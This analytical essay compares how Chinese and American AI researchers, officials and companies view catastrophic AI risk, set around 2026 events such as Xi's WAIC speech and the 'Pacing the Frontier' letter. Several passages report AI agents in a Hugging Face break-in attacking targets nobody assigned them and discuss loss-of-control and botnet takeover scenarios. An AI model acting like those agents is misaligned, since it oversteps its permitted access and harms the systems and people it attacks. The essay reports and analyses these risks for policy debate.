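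The host of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution spent two weeks in China in July 2026. In the episode *Nathan Goes to China*, he describes the 45-degree line as the organising idea of Chinese AI safety. He thinks Chinese models are visibly below the line and that people in the field there don't much dispute this. Anthropic, a competitor of the Chinese developers, sponsors the podcast, although the episode is largely a defence of China's record on AI safety.

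Zhou's rule doesn't cover what a laboratory should do when a rival ignores it. A laboratory that follows the rule alone may fall behind its rivals, so the rule would work much better if competitors adopted it together.

### Harm from the rivalry itself

Xue told Sanders that the first thing to change is the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China. He sees a worldwide competition to build the best model that is safe and reliable, and he said a disruptive innovation could change which companies lead.

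Xue's description isn't obviously reassuring. In the 2013 model, more competitors make a disaster more likely, so a worldwide race could be more dangerous than one between two countries. His description would help mainly by lowering enmity. He also assumed that the winner would need to be safe, which is true only if customers or governments punish unsafe models.

He proposed that the two countries look for "safe zones" where their interests overlap, such as technical standards for safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He also said it would be frightening if a few countries and companies owned the most powerful AI and the rest of the world had nothing, a danger that neither Angus nor Semafor mentions in describing Wired's article.

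The reaction in Washington showed how hard such cooperation would be. In an editorial, The Washington Post called Sanders's idea of AI cooperation a dangerous fantasy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article republished by Tsinghua University, Dong Ting (2025) argues that defining AI's dangers has become part of the competition over AI. Dong asks why scientists from rival countries agree at conferences that AI threatens human survival, yet their countries then go back to competing. Dong suggests that whoever defines the danger gains influence over the rules. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley's companies look like essential partners in controlling it.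 Europe stresses ethics, which suits its experience as a regulator, while China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies likewise choose safety benchmarks on which they do well.

This is a useful warning about motives, but it doesn't settle whether a danger is real. A company can profit from warning about a real danger, and Dong accepts that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential. The national pattern is also less clear than Dong suggests. By Dong's account, fear of superintelligence would be an American concern, but Zeng and Xue, who both work at Chinese institutions, signed the statement against it.

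The case that rivalry causes harm rests on general reasoning, simplified models and the record of what governments have done, because no experiment can compare the same decade with and without the rivalry. Tong and colleagues blame the race to AGI for leaving safety behind, but their experiments tested AI models, not the effects of competition. A model could fail their tests in the same way whether its developer neglected safety because of a foreign rival, a domestic one or impatience.

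## How widely are these fears shared in China?

Wired's headline implies that alarm is common among China's leading AI experts. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan are worried, but both run institutes that study AI safety or governance, and most of the people who build Chinese models work elsewhere. The evidence about everyone else is mixed, and much of it concerns dangers other than those Wired described.

### The people a reporter meets

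An article about fears of catastrophe can hardly avoid interviewing a disproportionate number of worried researchers. If Wired's reporter worked at the BAAI conference, which had AI safety among its topics, safety researchers would have been easy to find. An engineer who never thinks about catastrophe would have had little reason to give an interview about it. Suppose, hypothetically, that one Chinese AI researcher in ten is badly worried, and that worried researchers are five times as likely as the others to talk to a foreign journalist about the subject. They would then make up about 36 per cent of the people interviewed. If they were ten times as likely, they would be a majority.

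*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains two visitors' quite different impressions of July's conference. Alvin Wang Graylin, who spoke to laboratory leaders and people close to the regulators, reported that the laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules. He said loss of control is largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions are paying it more attention. Paul Triolo, his colleague at the Asia Society, concentrated on the safety panels and closed meetings. He found that thinking had changed a great deal in a year and that China's safety community now deserved to be taken seriously. Both men are probably right about the people they met, so a reporter who had met only Triolo's contacts could have written Wired's headline in good faith.

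Published collections of Chinese warnings have the same weakness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American advocacy group, was looking for such statements when it compiled *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which includes a prediction that AI could in the long term replace humanity and drive it extinct. The collection shows that people in China hold these views and can publish them, but not that the views are typical.

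Even if most academics shared a fear, it might not affect policy much. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a lively debate among Chinese academics and commentators, but one that seems to have had limited influence on the government, which has become more cautious about new rules.

### The charge of "fearmongering"

The most visible evidence against Wired's account appeared in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the leading laboratories to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, issued a response that *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) calls a sharp rebuke. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the Special Competitive Studies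 Project, an American think tank, says the ministry dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering". The journalist Liza Lin reported that month that Chinese developers also dismissed the American alarm as hypocrisy.

Chinese state media made a similar accusation in detail. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were also buying computing power, preparing new models and planning to list on the stock market. It concluded, with support from Chinese technology analysts, that their real aim was to keep control of the market. Experts quoted in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) went further, arguing that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

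These are accusations about motives, and a person can make them while believing that the danger is real. Amodei had given Chinese readers good grounds for suspicion by describing the race as one between democratic and authoritarian governments and wanting to widen America's lead. Even a Chinese developer who was terrified of superintelligence might have resented the essay. The Global Times reporters accepted that there were "legitimate safety concerns" for the world to discuss. In the same newspaper, Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) reported an expert's view that no winner of the race could escape AI's risks, which is close to the main claim of Wired's article. The anger in September is therefore poor evidence of how many people in China are afraid.

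Better evidence of indifference comes from people who were discussing the danger itself. Many in China see the American fear of an unstoppable AI as remote and distinctly Western, according to a New York Times report by Lily Kuo, reprinted in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible. That confidence is reasonable for a model that runs in one company's data centre, but misplaced for an open-weight model, because a blackout in China would not stop the copies running in other countries.

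A major think tank affiliated with the Chinese state also accepts that AGI could bring a risk of loss of control, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. But it gives the risk medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term. Its disagreement with Zeng is therefore partly about timing. If its experts came to expect AGI sooner, the same reasoning would lead them to give the risk higher priority.

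Gao Wen co-authored the 2021 paper that called disaster the default result of an intelligence explosion, but on 2 December 2026 he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) takes the remarks from a South China Morning Post report. Gao wanted regulators to concentrate on making systems trustworthy. Other Chinese experts also rejected American calls to slow down but supported safety measures and global cooperation, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

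Gao may have changed his mind since 2021, or he may never have agreed with the whole paper. He could also hold both positions consistently, since someone can think a runaway AI would be disastrous, expect it to be decades away and oppose limits on today's models. His example is a reason to separate two questions that the headline combines: whether Chinese experts are afraid, and whether they would accept a slower pace. The public record points much more toward "no" on the second question than on the first.

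### What Xi Jinping and his officials have said

Xi Jinping's keynote speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026 included his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute. She was writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech. In January Xi had given a similar warning at a Politburo study session, but about future technologies in general. At WAIC he also distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. Inherent risks would include flaws in a model's design, so Arcesati thinks the phrase may show a growing worry that AI will behave unpredictably.

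Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed how prominently safety featured. Chinese leaders used to leave it until the end of their remarks on AI, or list it among other topics. Lu thinks they considered the dangers of frontier models distant while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, Lu says, the dangers are more immediate, and China also needs foreign customers and governments to trust it. Lu does not say which motive matters more. At the conference, a leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

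The speech commits the state to building a safety system, but not to any limit on AI. *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi asked for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. In Xinhua's account, safety is the second of four points, after openness and innovation, and no level of capability is given at which a developer would have to stop. Xi also repeated China's complaint that others were "overstretching" national security, according to AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026). Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China nevertheless expects more testing before release in China and stricter rules on what companies can release.

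It is also unclear what Xi wants the system to prevent. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", but Arcesati points out that by that they can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that the leadership is yet worried about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Officials could therefore carry out Xi's instructions by building a better system for censoring chatbots.

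Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described six main risks from AI in an essay, including a threat to the security of the political regime. He did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*. His first concern was that hostile forces would use fake audio, video and automated accounts to divide society, and he warned that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could set off unrest. His second was cyberattacks. Earlier that month, a small team of researchers in California had used AI tools to simulate a major breach of WeChat, the app that much of Chinese daily life depends on. WeChat's owner, Tencent, has since dealt with the problem.

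Chen is alarmed, and his fear of AI-powered hacking overlaps with the one Semafor found in Wired's article. But he wants stronger Party leadership, tighter data governance and more domestic technology, not slower development. Lee concludes that Americans mostly argue about safety versus speed, while the Chinese state weighs control against speed. In Lee's account, the security ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content, favour control, while the planning and industry ministries favour speed because they have to deliver the AI Plus plan. Its targets are more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. People who worry about frontier risks have far less power than either group.

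### The *Qiushi* article and the Party press

In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning much closer to the fears of Western researchers. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the article warned that an "intelligence explosion" might leave AI with aims that conflict with what people expect of it, and that this could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said that no Chinese outlet of comparable authority had used stronger language about existential risk.

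Some Chinese readers take *Qiushi*'s term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve AI improving itself. The threat to human survival doesn't depend on that phrase, however. The article appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, so the editors may have had foreign readers in mind as well as Party members.

The article doesn't bind any ministry. As jacquesthibs points out, readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for a slowdown. Its main effect is probably to make it easier for other people to voice these fears. An official who raises the danger of extinction can now cite the Party's own journal, which makes the idea harder to dismiss as a Western fantasy.

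Party and state publications had disagreed about the subject all year. In January the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, featured Zeng Yi in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue about why superintelligence concerns the whole world. In February China Daily ran an opinion article, *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the heading "Better slow than sorry". The article described superintelligence as a life-like entity that people might not be able to understand or control, and asked what would happen if it turned out to be "super-malevolent".

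On 11 June, one day before the BAAI conference opened, *Qiushi*'s website carried an essay with the opposite message. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), Yang Jianlei described AI as a tool of production, with no consciousness or values of its own. Yang and the researcher Angus quoted both happened to use the image of fog, within weeks of each other, to support nearly opposite attitudes to alarm. Yang meant public misunderstanding, including panic about machines replacing people, that could lead China into a strategic mistake. The researcher presumably meant a real inability to see ahead.

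### An association without legal powers

The China AI Safety and Development Association is an institution that addresses some of these concerns. Triolo calls its appearance at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 an important milestone. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) considered it a pivotal moment for China's approach to frontier AI in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, though they expected domestic obstacles and rivalry with the United States to cause difficulties.

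The association is a coalition whose members include BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government-linked research academy, CAICT, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. This means the government doesn't have to choose one of several institutions that all claim the same expertise, but the association has limited resources. Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably its strongest member technically. Triolo describes the laboratory's OpenCompass system, which covers hundreds of benchmarks, as shared infrastructure for comparing models. At WAIC, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, described a single process for testing an AI system's abilities, safety and use of tools throughout its development.

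Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand to see a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect the regulators' decisions. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. The government's support for the association shows that it wants the expertise, but not that it would let the experts stop a product.

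Official standards are somewhat more concrete. The Cyberspace Administration's latest AI safety framework lists loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats among the risks, Lee notes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the version released in September 2025 as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI's risks. The framework is therefore good evidence that concern about loss of control has become mainstream among specialists, and better evidence than any interview, because many people had to agree on the text. But the administration uses its yearly updates partly as an alternative to new binding law, according to Geopolitechs.

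### How to interpret public statements

It is hard to tell how widely these fears are shared, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A speaker who calls for it may be thinking of a rogue AI, a data leak or a threat to Party rule, and the speaker's examples are usually a better guide to the meaning than the word itself. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ in fundamental ways. But the investor Kevin Xu told AFP, for *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), that Chinese and American concerns have more similarities than differences. Xu's view is easier to defend for hacking and misuse, which trouble both governments, than for political content.

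Political limits also make some statements more informative than others. Gao's remark about development matched the government's position, and he sits on a national advisory committee on AI, so he might have said it whatever he privately believed. Zeng and Xue's signatures on the statement against building superintelligence are stronger evidence of conviction, because the state has not adopted that position. The People's Daily interviewed Zeng after he had issued such warnings for years, which suggests that the limits on this subject are fairly loose.

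The audience also matters. In September Xiao Qian, a deputy dean of Xue's institute, wrote in the American magazine Foreign Policy that China was forming a consensus on AI safety similar to the American one. As evidence, the Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), cites public remarks by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai's cofounder Jie Tang on AGI, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao was arguing for talks between the two governments and so had a reason to stress agreement. Two months earlier, laboratory staff in Shanghai had given Graylin a different account, which is more believable because it was less flattering to the laboratories.

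Statements made after Xi's speech are harder to interpret, because an official or executive who mentions "loss of control" may simply be following him. Wired's article came out at least three weeks before the speech, so the researchers who spoke to Wired were not echoing Xi's best-known remarks on the subject. This is one of the better reasons to believe that they meant what they said.

A Chinese researcher who never mentions catastrophe may think the idea is absurd, or may think it unwise to discuss while the government is promoting AI across the economy. The selection described earlier exaggerates worry, while self-censorship hides some of it, and nothing in the public record shows which effect is larger.

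### What Chinese companies do

Companies' actions should be better evidence of how widely these fears are shared than speeches are. In 2024 Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments, which are voluntary promises about frontier AI safety. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results, according to Lee, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests are serious or what they have found.

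Lee thinks that a Chinese developer is usually more afraid of breaking the rules on political content, which could jeopardise its business, than of some future level of capability. The developers Graylin met found the existing rules burdensome. New official tests also concentrate on familiar problems. Richard Chen reported in July 2026, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that the authorities had begun building a benchmark that covers data leaks and models making things up.

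The same think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority tested a set of coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Chen Yixin and the experts in Semafor's summary all worry about hacking, so this is a serious weakness by the standards of both governments.

Chinese laboratory staff told Graylin that US export controls are partly to blame if laboratories test less thoroughly. Testing uses computing power, which the controls make scarce, so a laboratory short of processors is more likely to skimp on it. The argument is plausible but self-serving, because the request Graylin heard most often was for the United States to take Chinese companies off its restriction lists. However, the controls don't prevent a laboratory with few processors from training a smaller model and testing it properly.

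Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics suggests a simpler reason in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, a set of interviews with about a dozen specialists. He says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They expect the Americans to solve the hard problems of alignment and security first and hope to build on that work. This is a sensible way for a company a few months behind to save money, as long as the dangers appear in American models first and American companies publish what they learn. But Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence secret, and the strategy becomes riskier as the gap closes.

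Chinese developers may still be afraid. The 2013 race model suggests that a frightened company that minds losing could cut its precautions just as a complacent one would. The developers' conduct does show that any fear inside the companies has not yet been strong enough to overcome commercial pressure and the state's other demands.

### Expecting AGI but not superintelligence

Chinese companies may also expect a less dangerous technology than their American rivals do. They strike jacquesthibs as having become "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take AGI seriously but not artificial superintelligence (ASI).

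There is now good evidence that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, although specialists such as Kyle Chan earlier thought China was not focused on it. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed Liang committed to building AGI. Liang had an incentive to sound ambitious to investors, but he wasn't addressing the public or foreign governments. Moonshot also names AGI as a goal. Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he describes himself as an outlier.

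Chinese laboratories may mean something modest by AGI. Graylin found that they define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Such a system would be a very valuable product and would threaten many jobs, but its makers might have no more reason to fear losing control of it than of a large workforce. Zeng's warnings are mostly about what would come after AGI, and the February article in China Daily likewise expressed alarm only about superintelligence.

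According to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, Chinese scientists tend to imagine human-level AI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, so they might not expect the sudden leap that many Americans fear. In Silicon Valley, people more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. A robot has to wait for real objects to move, so its learning can't speed up as abruptly as software can, and people would have more time to notice a problem. Both visions seem slightly suspect because, as Qian also observes, each suits its own country's strengths. China has factories and a robotics supply chain, while America has more chips.

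The second half of the claim is weaker. At least one large company is an exception, since Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence. Others are planning for AI to improve itself, which could lead to superintelligence. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without people.

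Someone who expects AI to improve itself but never go far beyond human ability has to believe that something will stop the improvement. Slow physical experiments or a shortage of chips might do so for a while. METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, although Anthropic had far more computing power than most Chinese laboratories. If Chinese companies find that their own systems are speeding up their research, they may quickly start to take superintelligence seriously.

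### What could change Chinese minds

Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every new development into a story about AGI, while China's political leaders examine new evidence without starting from that story. If he is right, a serious incident could change the leaders' views more than another open letter would.

The July break-in at Hugging Face was the first test of how widely these fears are shared, and the response was mixed. Zhong Yan, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website, compared OpenAI's agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), Zhong wrote that a capable system can be dangerous without malice, because it can combine thousands of small, harmless-looking steps into something its designers never imagined. Zhong concluded that a growing number of people regard loss of control as a real risk.

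Yet the warnings Zhong cited came from Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, not from Chinese scientists. Zhong also presented the break-in as proof that America pays too little attention to safety, and rejected giving up AI development. The accident made the danger more believable, but because it happened in an American laboratory, Zhong could treat the danger as mainly an American failing.

In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe sincerely in the threat of climate change after a turning point in the late 2000s. He points to China's attempts to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, and to cut emissions from steel and cement. Concern for energy security alone would not explain either effort. Chan thinks AI safety could follow the same path if policymakers come to see it as a domestic priority, and that presenting it as a foreign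 demand would get in the way. The comparison is limited because China had decades to reach its present view of the climate.

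## How do these fears compare with those of American researchers?

The evidence about American researchers is much fuller than the evidence about Chinese ones. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a public letter, Anthropic has published data on how AI speeds up the company's research, and its chief executive has written two essays calling for a slower pace.

### The July letter

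On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the full text. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

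They did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks this was deliberate, so that people who disagree about the size of the danger could sign. Fortune (2026) suggested the wording was also careful because the signers had reason to be wary of involving the government, which had recently restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the letter's list of signers on the first day. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 came from elsewhere. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

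In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, as had 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include people who do no research. Senior researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate. But the letter has the same weakness as Wired's interviews, because worried people had the most reason to take part.

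Some of the signers' comments closely resemble what Wired reportedly heard in China. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared that "margins for error will become increasingly small" under international pressure and that in such a race "no nation will win, and we will all lose together". Carroll's comment combines the narrowing road with the main claim of Wired's article, though Carroll may have read the article a month earlier. Shantanu Jain, also of OpenAI, used a driving image, writing that companies and countries have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down".

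The signers disagreed about China. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American laboratories could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat. Dylan Moore, a colleague in robotics, wanted the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors carried on. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety and that Americans should work with it. Jeff Klingner, another Google engineer, thought coordination would become possible once people in each country knew that people in the other also wanted to slow down. If Klingner is right, articles like Wired's could help bring about an agreement by making each side's views known to the other.

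### Anthropic's data and Amodei's plan

Much of the American worry concerns recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, contains some of the data behind it. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

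The company also gives each new model the same small research task, speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Claude is not as good at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. AI could therefore greatly speed up research while people still choose its direction, which Anthropic considers the most likely future. In another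 scenario, AI builds its own successors, and small faults in today's models might grow from one generation to the next until people lose control.

Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic admitted that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A commentary from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part.

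By September Amodei wanted an actual slowdown, not only the option of one. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had given them in the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but he offered no calculation to support this. The later Zero Energy result shows that AI can break into a hardened network, but hijacking the whole internet against active defenders would be vastly harder.

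His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in that order. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He wrote that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment.

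At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed turning this into law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he suggested requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help develop the next one, and letting the government block training or releases. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that he also wants federal law to let states go further. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first.

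Other American executives have moved in the same direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours in September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

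In Allen (2026), *AI employees sound alarm*, the Axios journalist Madison Mills reported, after talking to more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the companies should stop training new models.

### Americans who object

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the large companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that build many small custom models can't. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. An audit that costs $10 million would take 0.1 per cent of a $10 billion budget but 10 per cent of a $100 million one. But Amodei's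 proposals are for frontier companies, so the harm to small ones depends on which companies Congress decides to cover. VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and alter.

Sacks has doubted the alarm as well as the remedy. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that AI could kill everyone, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon was already among the July signers, so the concern at least predates the September debate. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) likewise treats existential risk as Anthropic's marketing. The Fudan commentary also discusses the company's safety message as long-term positioning, so this suspicion exists in both countries.

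In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. Someone who fears catastrophe could make the same objection, and it would be an argument for stricter government control than most executives want.

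The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) recorded two other complaints, that the signers were naive about China and that they were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual reply to the second, describing a consensus that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. That is too strong, because Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by about six weeks. A company can slow down somewhat on its own, though probably not enough to change the pace of the whole field.

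Nate Soares of the advocacy group MIRI thought the July letter was far too soft. He questioned whether security measures would work against a machine that had begun to improve itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also of MIRI, had already proposed that the United States and China lead an agreement to limit both large training runs and dangerous research. The agreement would include verification because neither side trusts the other.

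### The same five questions

The table compares Americans who have raised the alarm with Chinese researchers who have discussed the danger in public. Neither column describes a typical researcher.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Which danger comes first? | AI research that speeds up beyond human control, with hacking close behind | Loss of control for Zeng Yi; unreliable systems for Zhang Bo; hacking for Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang |
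| How likely is human extinction? | Above 10 per cent within ten years, according to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | Zeng supports those who warn of it but gave Sanders no number |
| Is superintelligence expected soon? | Within ten years, according to some signers | Huang Tiejun expects AGI in about 2045; some companies plan self-improving models much sooner |
| Should development slow down? | July signers want the option; Amodei wants a slower pace now; some staff want training to stop | Zeng and Xue Lan oppose building superintelligence; Gao Wen opposes restrictions |
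| Who should act? | The US government, with China joining an international effort | Both countries together, through shared standards, according to Xue |

The two groups agree most about hacking, the danger that Semafor found in Wired's article. Amodei's botnet is an extreme version of it. Both groups also fear losing control of AI, but they tend to expect this to start in different places. In the American documents it starts inside a laboratory, where AI takes over the work of improving AI. Zeng and Zhang worry more about people handing decisions to systems that they can't understand or rely on. Huang and Gao's 2021 paper is an exception, since its argument about machines that rewrite themselves is nearly the same as the July letter's.

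The Americans are more willing to put numbers on the risk of extinction, but their numbers vary enormously. Soares describes a dispute between experts who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others who put it above 90. Hubinger's figure, which Trent reported, is one person's judgement. The 2021 paper called disaster the default result of an intelligence explosion, a claim that applies only if an explosion happens. It sounds far more alarming than "above 10 per cent", but someone who believed it and put the chance of an explosion at one in ten would arrive at 10 per cent overall. The phrasing alone therefore can't show which country's researchers are more afraid.

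The difference looks largest on timing. Michael Tontchev, a safety engineer at Meta, expects superhuman AI within 3 to 10 years. An anonymous signer from Anthropic said colleagues were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or four. Huang estimates that AGI, a lesser achievement, is nearly 20 years away.

Part of the gap probably comes from what researchers see at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work there every month. A researcher whose laboratory has weaker models and fewer chips sees less of this. The evidence about Chinese companies is mixed, however, since Z.ai's plan for a model that trains itself resembles the ambitions of AI companies in San Francisco.

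Whether researchers support slowing down depends partly on how soon they expect the danger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, divides the July letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. A Chinese researcher could agree that full automation would be dangerous but deny that it is close, and would then see little reason to restrict today's models. This may be why Gao opposes restrictions.

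The two countries disagree less about the pace than the exchange of insults in September suggested, and the divisions within each are at least as wide as the one between them. Zeng and Xue take a stricter position on superintelligence than Amodei, who wants to keep building under supervision. Gao and Sacks, for different reasons, both resist restrictions that the more worried researchers in their own countries would welcome.

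The sharpest conflict is over who should act and on what terms. The July signers addressed the US government. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate among themselves before or while they approach China, and he wants tighter limits on chips. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI and should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese researcher who shares all of Amodei's fears could still object to a plan that asks China to slow down while America works to keep it behind.

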